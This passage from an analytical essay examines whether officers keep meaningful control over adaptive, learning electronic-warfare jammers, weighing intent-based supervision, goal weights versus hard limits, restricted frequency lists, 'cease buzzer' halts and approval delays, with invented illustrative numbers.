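A jammer does not have to do equally well on every test. The officer has less to catch in flight if the jammer's limits reliably keep it off protected frequencies, and must rely more on intervention if those limits are loose. But if neither intent nor constraints affect what the jammer does and nobody can intervene, making someone answerable for the result does not create control.

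### The argument that control is nominal

A critic of supervision by intent could argue as follows.

1. Nobody chooses any particular transmission.
2. The intent that people state leaves very different responses open.
3. A person who tries to intervene will usually be too late.
4. The operator cannot see most of the system's errors.
5. The system may change after people have approved it.
6. Therefore people neither shape nor bound what the system does, and their control is nominal.

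Supervision by intent leaves the choice of each transmission to the system, so by definition no person makes it. Some critics of autonomous weapons think there is no real human control without such choices. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Asaro and O'Connell, who hold that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. They contrast this view with that of Roorda, who thinks commanders keep sufficient control if they follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon.

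Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an event from a distance in space and time. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because commanders would have to understand a great deal about the machine, including whether an enemy could tamper with it. Older jamming supports the point about distance. The operator released a signal that engineers had written months earlier, yet few people would say it was uncontrolled.

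The premise about intent threatens control only on a strong reading, that an instruction leaves open differences people care about. A system told to "protect the strike aircraft" might obey by confusing a single radar for a minute, or by jamming a radio band that the enemy's air defences share with a civilian ambulance service. The weak reading, that the instruction leaves open thousands of technical settings, is certainly true, but no commander cares about most of them. Whether the strong reading is true depends on how people express their intent and what limits they add.

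Whether a person would intervene too late likewise depends on what they are trying to stop. Nobody can approve decisions one by one when each takes milliseconds. An officer who needs ten seconds to react cannot stop a harmful transmission that lasts half a second, but can still cut short one that would last an hour.

Hidden errors make delay worse, because an operator cannot correct a mistake until they know about it. The system's effectiveness assessment may not reveal such errors, because it checks for changes in the emitter under attack. It would probably miss a neutral user elsewhere who loses their signal.

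Learning in flight weakens the argument that people exercise control earlier, when they test and approve the system on the ground. Haigh argues that testers should validate the learning process instead of the finished model, because the model changes after deployment. Testers who follow this advice approve how the system learns, but they cannot review everything it will later learn.

Even so, the conclusion does not follow from the five premises. All of them could be true of a jammer with a filter in its transmitter that blocks a protected frequency. The filter works the same way whether or not the officer is paying attention, and whatever the software has learned. People chose that limit on what the system does. The argument would need a further premise that people cannot set limits that hold.

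The premises support the narrower claim that people have only nominal control over the choices their intent and limits leave open, and that this is a serious loss when people care about some of those choices.

### The argument from command

Officers have long controlled events without choosing each action. The U.S. Army's manual on command and control, *ADP 6-0* (2019), describes an approach called mission command. The commander states the purpose of an operation and the result it should achieve, and subordinates decide how to achieve it as the situation changes. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes NATO's definition of mission command as a style of command that states the "what" without necessarily prescribing the "how".

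The manual's reasons for this approach closely match those for cognitive jamming. No one person knows enough to make every important decision in combat, or can keep up with the number required. Plans meet conditions that nobody foresaw. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, thought the benefits of a commander's constant intervention "largely illusory". A commander who constantly intervenes makes subordinates less effective and takes on more work than he can do. An officer who insisted on approving every adjustment of a jammer would have the same problems.

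Commanders keep some control when they delegate. According to the manual, they decide how much authority to delegate based on the subordinate's capabilities and experience, and they keep certain decisions for themselves. They cannot delegate their responsibility.

A defender of supervision by intent can argue that if this is real control over people, an operator who states goals and limits to a jammer may have real control too. Engineers have also long made this comparison. Sheridan and Hennessy trace the term "supervisory control" to the similarity between how a supervisor deals with human staff and with automated subsystems.

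The argument shows that people can control actions they don't choose individually. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular jammer is under control, because that depends on whether the jammer is like a subordinate in the ways that make delegation work.

### How a jammer differs from a subordinate

In a paper summarised by the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), the security scholar Robert Bunker points out that mission command "is solely focused on humans waging war". Its theorists did not imagine armed robots. They could assume, among other things, that subordinates shared their commander's understanding of the situation, could ask questions, and knew they might have to answer for their conduct.

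Suppose a lieutenant has orders to silence a radio network and discovers that ambulances are using it. The lieutenant will probably stop, even though the order doesn't mention ambulances, because any officer knows the commander would not want them cut off. The manual encourages this kind of judgement and says that subordinates should understand both the situation and the commander's intent, and preferably also the intent of the commander two levels up. A jammer has only the goals, limits and data people have given it. If none of these distinguishes ambulances from other users, the jammer has no wider knowledge of the commander's wishes to draw on.

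A lieutenant who is unsure can also call headquarters. Designers could have a jammer do roughly the same by referring doubtful cases to the officer. Haigh says testers should evaluate, among other qualities, whether a learning system can determine its own confidence. But a system can be confident and wrong, as the wolf classifier would have been about a husky in the snow, and it would not refer those cases. Referral also takes time, which a crew under missile threat may not have.

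Accountability is harder to replace. A subordinate answers to the commander for how they use delegated authority, and may lose a career or go to prison for abusing it. Engineers can correct a jammer or remove it from service, but it has no career or freedom to lose. Bunker observes that machines do not understand "honor, integrity or self-sacrifice".

Schulzke argues that the chain of command can solve this problem because it already distributes responsibility among people at different levels. If autonomous weapons operate within it, the weapons' creators and civilian and military superiors can be responsible for what the weapons do. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, insists that responsibility must not be diluted or shifted away from the people who decide when and how to use force. The two positions are compatible in principle, but in practice each additional person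 who shares responsibility makes it easier for all of them to think that it belongs mainly to someone else. This is how the responsibility gap described by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven arises.

Some of the differences favour the jammer. Engineers with a simulator can put it through something close to the same engagement a thousand times with one detail changed, which a commander cannot do with a lieutenant. *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) stresses the need to gain real knowledge of autonomous systems through exercises, trials and use in the field. With enough testing, people might come to know some aspects of a jammer's behaviour better than they know a new officer's. But aircraft with the same software will tend to make the same mistake.

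The jammer should also be compared with real armies rather than an ideal one. According to Joint Base Langley-Eustis, General Stephen Townsend said that many American soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", and that for some the doctrine differed significantly from practice. Human delegation can be nominal too, for instance when a commander issues a vague intent and never learns how subordinates interpreted it.

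The comparison with command therefore holds to the extent that something else replaces shared understanding, questions and personal accountability. The obvious candidates are explicit limits, referral of doubtful cases and a person who can answer for the system. Explicit limits look like the weakest replacement, since someone has to think of them in advance, and armies adopted mission command largely because nobody can anticipate everything.

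### How much control jamming needs

DARPA's Tilghman gave AFCEA a different reason to accept autonomy. Artificial intelligence in electronic warfare does not control a lethal system, he said, and the consequences of a bad decision are "really quite low because they can be corrected almost immediately". He added that the alternate risks, presumably those of not using such systems, are very high.

If Tilghman is right, people need less control over a jammer than over a missile. That doesn't show that they have any control over the jammer, because lower stakes don't give an operator more influence over what a system does.

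How much control people need is still a fair question. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the standard vary with the setting, so a hospital robot should respond more readily to a person's distress than a shop robot. US policy on autonomous weapons likewise calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" (quoted in Miller's *Command Responsibility*, 2021). *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) argues that even some lethal weapons with a human on the loop may be morally acceptable under restrictive conditions. Modest human control could therefore be enough for a jammer, provided its mistakes really are minor and easy to correct.

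Tilghman did not say who would correct mistakes. If the officer does, he or she needs the time and knowledge to intervene, so Tilghman's argument depends on some of the control that it seems to make unnecessary. If the system corrects itself, it has to detect its mistakes, and it is most likely to miss those that affect someone other than its target.

Stopping a transmission also does not necessarily undo its effects. Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial* reports that Haigh told a conference panel that unfamiliar emitters "can be lethal in sub-minute time frames". Although a jammer is not itself a lethal weapon, if it chooses the wrong response to a radar guiding a missile, the crew may be killed before it can try a better one.

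The enemy may also exploit a jamming signal before anyone switches it off. JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026) mentions reports that Ukrainian forces hijacked Russian jamming signals to target command centres. Stopping the jamming would not undo such damage. The article gives no details, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens.

Haigh's warning also supports the other half of Tilghman's argument. She was urging the military to let machines make decisions in the field because an unfamiliar radar can kill before a person has worked out what to do. Filler makes a similar moral point about artificial intelligence in war generally, that refusing to use it may also leave a commander with dirty hands if it could reasonably have reduced civilian harm or protected friendly forces. These are good reasons to use a fast jammer, but they would hold even if nobody could control it.

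Tilghman's claim that mistakes are easy to correct is most convincing for a short burst against a radio network that no neutral party uses, when no aircraft's survival depends on the result. It is least convincing for an unknown radar that may be guiding a missile, because a mistake could be fatal and the officer has the least time to prevent it.

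## How intent and constraints become jamming choices

An officer who has too little time to correct a jammer depends on the instructions people gave it beforehand. The jammer's software receives those instructions as numbers and lists, and uses them to decide what to transmit. An order that any lieutenant would understand can lose much of its meaning when it is converted to this form, and the jammer's transmissions may break a limit even when the computer's log shows that it was met.

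### What people can specify

A jammer usually serves several goals that conflict. Protecting an aircraft may mean transmitting, while keeping it hidden means staying quiet. Engineers balance these goals with weights, numbers that set how much a gain on one goal counts against a loss on another. *A Dynamic UAVs Cooperative Suppressive Jamming Method with Joint Task Assignment* (2025), a study of drones that jam radars as a group, gives each radar a weight for how threatening it is and counts the drones' risk of detection as a penalty. A planner can set the priorities by choosing the weights, but when software calculates them from the radars' signals, the software is ranking the threats.

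The machine can also set the weights for the goals themselves. *Security and Privacy Challenges in Cognitive Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) describes a radio whose possible goals are low transmit power, a high data rate and secure communication. The radio's software assigns the weights according to the application in use. People would then control the balance only through the rule that links applications to weights.

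People can also name frequencies or emitters that the jammer must not disturb. Engineers can check a frequency limit by measuring the jammer's own transmissions at the antenna, but a limit on emitters depends on the software correctly inferring from a signal who is transmitting. If a planner forbids the jamming of ambulance radios, the jammer may still disturb one that the software misidentifies.

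Limits on power and emissions, like limits on frequency, apply to the jammer's own behaviour. Planners might cap its transmit power or keep it silent until the aircraft crosses a set line. They can also restrict the jammer to types of response that someone has reviewed.

Commanders also need to decide whether a system that learns in flight may experiment. The radio in the 2013 paper learns by trying combinations of settings and measuring how many errors each produces. If a jammer learns this way, a trial may reveal the aircraft or interfere with a neutral user. A commander might allow trials over empty sea but forbid them over a city. Without a separate instruction, the software has no basis for treating a trial differently from any other transmission.

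### The restricted frequency list

Armed forces limited jammers in some of these ways long before jammers could learn. Their main tool is the joint restricted frequency list. *The Joint Restricted Frequency List*, an appendix to an older US Army manual, describes it as a list, by time and place, of frequencies essential to the battle that friendly jammers may not target. *Control Mechanisms*, a text from an old Army course, defines the list's three categories of frequencies.

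| Category | What it covers | Why jammers leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Frequencies that nobody may jam for any reason | They are too important to lose; a distress channel would be an obvious candidate |
| Protected | Frequencies that friendly forces use, or will use, in a particular operation | Jamming them would disrupt one's own side |
| Guarded | Frequencies that the enemy uses and that friendly intelligence is exploiting | Listening is worth more than silencing |

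The reasons in the last column are partly inference, but the guarded category makes sense only as a judgement about purpose, in which someone has decided that listening to the enemy is worth more than silencing him. According to the old manual, the list shows the staff the commander's priorities for the spectrum. The list therefore records some of the intent behind the limits it sets.

According to the course text, commanders can lift a taboo for set periods, so the category is less absolute than its name suggests. A jammer that follows the taboo list therefore needs a clock and the latest version of the list. People can also lift a taboo by mistake.

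The Army called such lists negative control, because they allow jamming on every unlisted frequency. Under positive control, commanders clear particular frequencies for jamming, or keep the power to start and stop it themselves. The difference matters more with an adaptive jammer than it did with older equipment. If an unfamiliar emitter appears on an unlisted frequency, the jammer may attack it under negative control but must wait for someone to clear the target under positive control.

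The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020) places these decisions in a wider planning cycle. The joint force commander issues guidance, and the air, land and other components then ask a central staff cell for authority to transmit. The cell combines their requests into one plan and, once the commander approves it, turns it into operating instructions. One aim is to avoid what the doctrine calls friendly fire electromagnetic attack. Planning is centralized, but units carry out the plan with as much freedom as possible because the spectrum changes quickly.

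This cycle already produces limits that a cognitive jammer can use, but even careful planning does not guarantee that they will protect friendly signals. An Army lessons-learned paper on DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that American units were practically alone in the spectrum during two decades of combat and still ended up "jamming themselves". The paper does not blame restricted lists in particular, but its account suggests a greater risk on busier battlefields, where a jammer has more friendly signals to avoid and changes its own signal more often.

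### From instructions to a choice

India's defence ministry has stated more plainly than DARPA how a person's instructions should enter the decision. Its innovation programme, iDEX, invited companies to build a jammer that learns. iDEX's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare System* calls for near-optimal countermeasures, subject to equipment limits and "user-input restrictions and performance goals", and for a feedback loop that monitors and adjusts the jamming.

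Under this wording, the user's restrictions and the transmitter's physical limits both bound the software's search for a good answer. The wording is less clear about goals, since "user-input" may describe only the restrictions, in which case engineers could fix the goals at the factory. iDEX also does not identify the user, who could be a pilot or a planner on the ground. Since this is a request for proposals, it shows what the ministry wanted, not what any company has built.

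BBN, a research company owned by Raytheon, built the Strategy Optimiser to keep military radio networks working under interference and jamming. In *Cognitive electronic warfare*, published in *Intersec* magazine, Haigh and Julia Andrusenko (2021) call it the first known system of its kind to use machine learning during a mission. It has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part takes a description of the radio environment, predicts how well each available strategy would perform and selects the best. The slow part learns from the results and builds the performance models used for those predictions. The fast part triggers retraining when it detects that the models need updating.

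The division lets the system act immediately on what it already knows while it is still learning. Its learning method can work from very few examples, sometimes only one, and can run in under a millisecond. Haigh, Mackay and colleagues had earlier made the same method run 20 times faster on the general-purpose processors of two communications networks (*Machine Learning for Embedded Systems*, 2012). Haigh and Andrusenko report that the Strategy Optimiser performed well even when it started with no training data, but the article gives no figures for this and is a developer's account of her own field.

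Haigh and Andrusenko's diagram shows the system receiving a description of the environment and feedback on performance, and sending out decisions. It does not show where an operator would enter a goal or priority. Someone, presumably the engineers, must already have defined "performance". That may be enough for a radio network, because everyone who uses it wants messages to get through, but jamming has no such obvious single aim.

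Haigh and Andrusenko argue that, from an AI standpoint, protecting a radio and attacking one differ only in their objectives. This is good reason to think a jammer could use the same two-part design. But a jammer's performance models will usually rest on weaker data, because it has to infer from outside whether an enemy's messages are getting lost, while a network can count its own lost messages.

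A simple model captures most of what these designs have in common. People set a list of permitted responses and a weight for each goal. For every permitted response, the machine estimates the benefit to each goal. It then multiplies each estimate by the goal's weight, adds the results and transmits the response with the highest total:

total = (weight of goal 1 × expected benefit to goal 1) + (weight of goal 2 × expected benefit to goal 2) + …

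No public source shows that BLADE or ARC worked this way, and real systems are surely more complicated. But Haigh describes cognitive systems as choosing actions by expected reward, and *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020) expresses the same idea in economic terms, calling a cognitive radar "a constrained utility maximizer".

In this model, it matters a great deal whether an instruction becomes a weight or a limit. The drone study gives the risk of detection a weight, so a large enough gain against the radars can outweigh it. *Cognitive Non-Coherent Jamming Techniques for Frequency Selective Attacks* (Rosamilia, Aubry and colleagues, 2025) treats interference with friendly systems as a limit. Its jammer holds a library of friendly emitters and the interference each can tolerate, and pauses its transmission to detect which of them are active. The software then rules out any signal that would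 exceed a limit, however much damage that signal would do to the enemy. A commander who says "avoid the hospital's frequency" probably means a limit, and would be alarmed if an engineer entered it as a weight.

The weights people set also have an effect only in combination with the machine's estimates. The officer decides how much protection matters, for example, and the machine estimates how much protection each response is likely to give. A chart in Haigh's 2026 lecture compares nine countermeasures, and doing nothing, across six radio environments. It marks the measured values and fills in all the others with estimates.

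### Many intents, one behaviour

Suppose two hostile radars appear, and a jammer can concentrate its power on the more dangerous one, split its power between them or stay silent. The officer has two goals, protection and concealment, whose weights add up to 1. All the numbers below are invented.

| Response | Protection | Concealment | Total if protection weighs 0.3 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.7 |
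|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Split | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Stay silent | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

The jammer stays silent when the weight on protection is below 0.5 and concentrates when it is above 0.5. Splitting never wins, although it is a sensible response that hides the aircraft better than concentrating does and protects it far better than silence. Under a weighted sum, a compromise wins only if it outscores both extremes at the same weight. With a protection score of 0.6, splitting would need a concealment score above 0.5 to win at some weight.

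An officer might reasonably say, "Give me a protection score of at least 0.5, and after that keep me as well hidden as you can." Splitting is the right response to that order. No pair of weights can express the order, so an officer whose only control is a slider between protection and concealment cannot give it. A minimum protection score can express it, because it rules out silence and lets the jammer choose the better hidden of the two remaining responses. The Indian phrase "performance goals" would allow for such minimums, though iDEX does not say whether it intended them.

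Instead of splitting, the jammer could alternate, concentrating five-eighths of the time and staying silent for the rest. Its average scores would be 0.6 for protection and 0.5 for concealment, which is better than splitting. But these averages don't reflect what the crew experiences, because an enemy who has located the aircraft does not forget where it is when the jammer next goes quiet.

The example also shows that a change of intent may have no effect. If one officer sets protection at 0.55 and another at 0.95, the jammer behaves identically for both. That is harmless if both would have chosen to concentrate, but it is a loss of control if the first officer wanted something more cautious. Yet moving the setting from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the jammer from silence to full power. The jammer would pass the test of intent proposed earlier, which runs one scenario with two sets of priorities,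 at settings of 0.4 and 0.6, but fail it at 0.6 and 0.9. Testers would therefore have to try the whole range, and officers would need to know where the behaviour changes.

A supervisor also cannot work backwards from the jamming to the priorities behind it. *Adversarial Radar Inference* examines whether an observer can estimate the goals of an enemy's cognitive radar from its actions. The method looks for a set of goals consistent with what the radar does, but more than one set may fit. In the invented example, someone who watches the jammer concentrate learns only that protection has a weight of at least 0.5. An officer could therefore watch a whole mission without discovering that a planner had loaded the wrong weight.

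The switching point depends on numbers that the officer did not choose. If the machine lowers its estimate of the protection gained by concentrating from 0.9 to 0.7, the point moves from 0.5 to about 0.57. If the officer had set the weight at 0.55, the jammer would now stay silent where it had previously attacked, although nobody had changed the intent. This change may be right if the new estimate is better, but an enemy may also try to cause such changes. The 2013 paper on sensor networks describes belief-manipulation attacks, in which an attacker misleads a radio's learning software so that it settles on worse choices.

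The switching point also depends on how engineers scale the scores. If they had halved every concealment score, which would be an equally reasonable way to label the same three responses, the switch would come at 0.33. A weight of 0.4 would then mean "hide" on an aircraft using one scale and "fight" on an aircraft using the other. Officers can use weights well only if they know what a given setting will make the jammer do, and that takes rehearsal with the actual system.

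### What the intent leaves out

A consideration that nobody has entered in the model is harder to notice than a wrong weight, because the model's output is the same as if that consideration had a weight of zero.

Suppose two available responses would satisfy the order to protect the strike aircraft. One scores 0.90 for protection and leaves an ambulance service's radios alone, while the other scores 0.91 and cuts them off. If nobody has told the system about ambulances, it will choose the second for a gain of 0.01. The software will have made no error, and its log will record that it followed the officer's intent as well as it could.

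The problem probably grows with the number of options. An engineer who writes ten responses for a threat library can check who else each one might affect, but software that adjusts a thousand settings searches combinations that no one has reviewed. The more it searches, the more likely it is to find one that does slightly better on the stated goals but harms something people forgot to state.

Military orders between people contain much that is never expressed in numbers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect a commander's guidance for the spectrum to include at least an operational approach, a mission statement, planning guidance, the commander's intent and a list of the information the commander most needs. A jammer receives only the parts that someone has translated into weights and limits. The parts left out may explain why the commander cares about a particular valley or wants no attention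 drawn to a particular route.

A longer list of limits helps only with problems people have thought of. Planners could find some of the others by running the jammer in a simulator with the proposed intent and checking its effects, including those on emitters nobody meant to attack. If it blocks an ambulance service's radios, they add a limit and run it again. A good commander does something similar by asking subordinates to explain a plan back before they leave. The simulation can reveal harm to the ambulance service only if the simulator includes that service, so planners still have to imagine who might be present, though not every way the jammer could harm them.

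Intent can also become incomplete after take-off. An attack mission may turn into the rescue of a shot-down crew, and frequencies that hardly mattered an hour earlier may become the most important in the area. The jammer keeps operating under the goals and limits set for the original mission unless an officer can add a new one in flight and does so.

### Limits that fail while the system obeys them

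Suppose planners do remember the ambulances. They enter ambulance radios as protected emitters and allow the jammer to attack a target only if it estimates a less than 1% chance that the target is protected. During a campaign, the jammer attacks 200 targets and estimates a 0.5% chance for each, but the true rate is 5%. These numbers are also invented.

The system's estimates imply that it will hit one protected emitter in the 200 engagements (200 × 0.005), but it will actually hit about ten (200 × 0.05). Each attack still complies with the rule because each estimate is under 1%, so an inspector who read only the jammer's log would find no violations.

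An estimate could be wrong by that much for ordinary reasons. Engineers may have trained the software on signals recorded in peacetime, or an ambulance service may have bought new radios since. The jammer that Rosamilia and colleagues describe can protect only the friendly emitters that it recognises from its library. Such errors also tend to cluster. All ten violations might involve a single ambulance network that the software misidentified every time, which would be much worse for the people who depend on it than ten scattered mistakes.

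The mistake would be easy to detect if someone knew whose signals the jammer had attacked. If the 0.5% estimate were right, five or more violations in 200 engagements would happen less than once in 200 such campaigns, so ten would be strong evidence that the estimate was wrong. But the evidence is with ambulance crews on the ground who lost radio contact and may not know why, so the unit that flies the jammer needs some way to hear from them.

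The rule would also have allowed violations even if the estimates had been perfect. A jammer that attacked 200 targets, each with a risk just under 1%, would hit nearly two protected emitters on average. In effect, the rule changes "must not jam" to "must rarely jam". Planners may have good reason to accept this change, since software that identifies emitters by their signals can seldom be certain, but they should know they are accepting it.

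Equipment, as well as a wrong estimate, can cause a jammer to exceed a limit. Rosamilia and colleagues examined what happens when hardware converts a calculated jamming signal into a transmission. The calculated signal leaves gaps at the frequencies of friendly systems, but less precise converters round its values more coarsely, which partly fills the gaps and lets more interference reach those systems. A program that checks only the calculated signal would miss this effect. In laboratory trials with software-defined radios, the signals kept the required shape.

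Speed makes this worse in their designs. The faster of their two methods controls which frequencies the jammer avoids but not how thoroughly it avoids them. With the slower method, working in shorter segments saves time but reduces control over the gaps. A jammer that must adapt quickly may therefore keep to its limits less exactly when an officer has the least chance to check.

### Blocks, margins and silence

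The most dependable remedy is a block that does not rely on an estimate, such as a filter in the transmitter. Suppose a filter had blocked transmission in a band used by eight of the ten protected emitters in the example. It would have protected those eight even though the software misjudged every one. It would not have protected the other two, which share frequencies with the enemy, and hostile radios inside the blocked band could not have been jammed. Engineers would still have to measure what leaves the antenna, because a filter can be faulty.

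Blocks suit taboo frequencies best, since these are supposed to stay clear whatever happens. But taboos can be lifted for set periods, and the block then has to be lifted too. If the jammer's software can do this, a software error can lift the block at the wrong time. Allowing only a person to lift it keeps the block independent of the software, but somebody has to be available when the period begins.

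For emitters that share a band with the enemy, planners can add a safety margin. If their real limit is a 1% chance that the target is protected, they might let the jammer attack only when it estimates that chance at below 0.1%. In the example, this would have prevented all ten violations, because every estimate was 0.5%, but it would also have stopped the other 190 attacks. Whether sparing ten protected emitters is worth leaving 190 others unjammed depends on which emitters they are, and is a decision for a commander.

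A margin also must be about as large as the error it covers, and nobody knows in advance how large that error will be. It would make sense to require a wide margin for unfamiliar emitters and a narrow one for radars that analysts have studied for years. The jammer would then need to recognise when a signal is unfamiliar, which is easier than identifying its owner but still not certain. An ambulance radio that resembles a well-known military set would get the narrow margin.

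Planners could go further and make silence the default, so that the jammer transmits only when it has a positive reason to. This is the old idea of positive control. If the instructions list what the jammer may target rather than what it must avoid, it will leave alone any emitter that nobody thought of, such as an ambulance service's radio.

DARPA funded BLADE and ARC to deal with emitters missing from every list, so a jammer that may attack only listed targets would have to ignore the very emitters they were meant to counter. Defaulting to silence can also be fatal for a crew with a missile on the way. In the first example, silence scored only 0.1 for protection.

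A workable permission would probably describe what an emitter does instead of what it is. Planners could forbid jamming unfamiliar radios over a city but allow it against any radar that holds its beam on the aircraft. The software would still have to judge whether a radar is doing that, but it has much better evidence about a beam aimed at its own receiver than about who owns a radio on the ground.

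## Whether the operator can intervene in time

Some mistakes will get past the limits, however carefully planners write them, and someone then has to stop the jammer before the damage becomes serious.

### Machine time and human time

Haigh writes that cognitive radio-frequency systems make decisions in "milliseconds or faster", and robots working in groups in "milliseconds or slower". She envisages the radio-frequency systems working "with minimal human supervision". DARPA never published a response time for ARC.

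People are much slower. Someone waiting to press a button when a light comes on takes about a quarter of a second. Drivers commonly need one to two seconds to brake for something unexpected, even after years of practice. An electronic warfare officer may have to read a display, work out which emitter is affected and decide whether the jamming is worth the harm. Doing all that in two seconds would be very quick, and taking ten would not be surprising.

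A hypothetical jammer with a 10-millisecond loop makes 100 choices a second. An officer who needs two seconds to notice a mistake and act stops the jammer after 200 choices, and one who needs ten seconds stops it after 1,000. Approving every choice would be impractical, since the jammer makes 360,000 in an hour and approving them at two seconds each would take 200 hours.

The count overstates the officer's problem, because most of those 200 choices would probably be small adjustments to jamming already under way. If the jammer was attacking the wrong radio, the officer has let through a single two-second mistake. Haigh also shows two timescales for artificial intelligence in this field, "seconds or faster" and "minutes-to-days". The slower one presumably applies to planning and managing the mission, where people decide what the jamming is for.

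### What an officer can stop

An officer might try to stop a single transmission, a type of response, the jamming of one emitter, or all transmissions. The durations in this table are invented, and the last column assumes the officer takes two seconds.

| What the officer stops | How long it would otherwise last | Share already over |
|---|---|---|
| One transmission | 10 milliseconds | All of it |
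| One type of response | 10 seconds | 20% |
| Jamming of one emitter | 1 minute | 3% |
| All transmission | 30 minutes | 0.1% |

Even an attentive officer could not veto individual transmissions. Silencing the whole jammer is easier, and even a 20-second delay would take up only about 1% of the half hour.

These shares are a fair guide to the harm only if the harm builds up steadily. An ambulance dispatcher who loses a channel for two seconds can repeat the message. But one transmission may reveal a hidden aircraft, and stopping later transmissions does not hide it again. The officer has to rely on limits set beforehand to prevent that kind of harm.

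Banning a type of response is also of limited use, because it leaves the jammer's goals unchanged. In the weighted model described earlier, the jammer would switch to the permitted response with the next-highest total, which might cut off the same ambulance crews. The officer could ban that response too, and then the next. It would be better to stop all jamming of that emitter, or of the whole frequency band if the jamming signal is spilling over from another target.

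### "Cease buzzer"

Armed forces already have a standing order, "cease buzzer", that tells a crew to stop jamming. "Buzzer" is radio shorthand for electronic jamming. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Performing Electronic Attack in the United States and Canada* (2011) sets out the procedure for tests, training and exercises, but does not govern combat.

Under this manual, an authorised spectrum user who fears for the safety of a flight may call the jamming crew directly. The crew must stop immediately and tell the caller they have done so. Airborne crews therefore have to listen continuously to an emergency frequency as well as the one assigned for such calls. Someone with a different complaint, such as harmful interference, contacts the controlling agency and specifies the affected band and how long the jamming should stop. The agency passes the order to the crew at once, and whoever asked for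 the halt says when jamming may resume.

A unit that wants to jam nationally controlled frequencies must apply 60 days ahead, but an air traffic controller can stop the jamming with one call. To prevent casual interruptions, the manual lists four valid reasons to end approved jamming: flight safety, harmful interference, operational secrecy, and a decision by the unit doing the jamming.

For military operations generally, the Joint Chiefs of Staff use the term "electromagnetic attack control authority" for a commander's power to order transmissions to start or stop. Under their 2020 doctrine, the joint force commander should delegate this authority to the lowest level at which the holder understands the electromagnetic surroundings, has positive control of the jammer, and can monitor its transmissions and judge what needs correcting. The staff authority that coordinates the spectrum for the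 whole force does not track and direct individual transmissions.

An electronic warfare officer could hold this authority if the commander delegated it to that level. A headquarters without a live picture of the jamming would be a poor choice, even if it could reliably switch the jammer off. Monitoring is probably the hardest condition to meet with a cognitive jammer, because the officer first has to notice that something is wrong.

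The same Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine lets the coordinating authority lift a restriction on a frequency when attacking that frequency would gain more than friendly forces would lose. It also makes a large exception for the self-protection of friendly forces, which "has priority over all controls". This makes sense for a crew with a missile on the way. But in an adaptive jammer, the software may be the first to conclude that the aircraft is under attack. If that conclusion alone can trigger the exception, one misjudged radar signal could let the jammer transmit on restricted frequencies. Commanders would need to decide whether the software may invoke self-protection without a person's agreement.

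The exercise procedure would also need changes for war. A voice call on an emergency frequency works during exercises because crews can trust the caller, but an enemy who learned the phrase could use it to silence a jammer. Crews would presumably have to check the caller's identity, which would add seconds to every halt. An ambulance service in a war zone may also have no frequency on which to reach the crew.

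### Approval, veto and change of mode

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale of ten levels of automation. At the first level a person does the work, and at the tenth the computer decides everything, including whether to tell anyone. Levels 5 to 7 matter most for a jammer. At level 5, the computer acts only if a person approves. At level 6, it announces its next action and leaves time for a veto. At level 7, it acts and then informs the person.

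A human in the loop corresponds to level 5. "On the loop" can mean level 6, or level 7 if the person can still stop what the system has started. The difference between levels 6 and 7 is large for a fast machine. If the invented jammer had to wait two seconds for a possible veto before each choice, as level 6 requires, every choice would take about 200 times as long.

| Arrangement | Level | Delay for the jammer | If the officer is busy |
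|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | 5 | Until the officer answers | It stays silent |
| Announcement with time for a veto | 6 | The length of the veto period | It transmits |
| Veto during action | 7 | None | It keeps transmitting |
| Change of mode between actions | Moves between levels | None once the mode is set | It stays in the last mode |

Unlike a veto, a change of mode hardly depends on reaction time, because the officer makes it before the jammer meets the new emitters. Before the aircraft reaches a city, for example, the officer might set the jammer to require approval before it attacks any radio. But the officer has to anticipate the change in conditions, and the equipment has to allow mode changes in flight. Nobody has publicly confirmed that ARC does.

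An officer can approve a target and a type of response, and the jammer can then make fine adjustments without further approval. The officer has time to decide because these stay the same long enough for a person to consider them. If a jammer needs three minutes to work out how to deny an unfamiliar radio network, which would fit Lockheed Martin's description of BLADE, an officer who takes five seconds to approve the attack adds less than 3% to the wait.

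### What approval costs under missile attack

The case for operator approval is much weaker when a radar is guiding a missile, because the jammer may have only one engagement to find a response that works.

Suppose a missile will arrive in 20 seconds. The jammer needs one second to prepare a response and two more to check whether the response is working, so it can complete six attempts. If an officer takes five seconds to approve each one, every attempt lasts eight seconds and the jammer can complete only two. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, the jammer succeeds about 95% of the time working alone (1 − 0.6⁶) and 64% of the time with approval (1 − 0.6²).

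All these numbers are invented, and real attempts would not be independent. A jammer that learned from its first failure might do better on the second attempt, while one whose model of the radar was wrong might fail all six times. Even so, requiring approval would take away most of the crew's chances to recover from a bad first response.

The officer might use the five seconds to discover that the radar is friendly or that the supposed missile does not exist. That would be valuable if such errors were common and easy to see, but five seconds is very little time to find one. Brief jamming will often do limited harm if there is no missile, whereas a delay may kill the crew if there is one.

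Before take-off, a commander could authorise any reviewed type of response against a radar that appears to be guiding a missile at the aircraft. The commander would accept the risk of some mistaken jamming in exchange for a faster response. Distant search radars do not justify the same permission, because an officer may have minutes to consider them.

### Whether a halt is too blunt

A critic may accept that an officer can stop a jammer in time and still deny that this amounts to control. An officer who can only silence the jammer can prevent some harm but has no say in how it protects the aircraft. The officer may also be afraid to silence it, because that would end the protection as well as the mistake.

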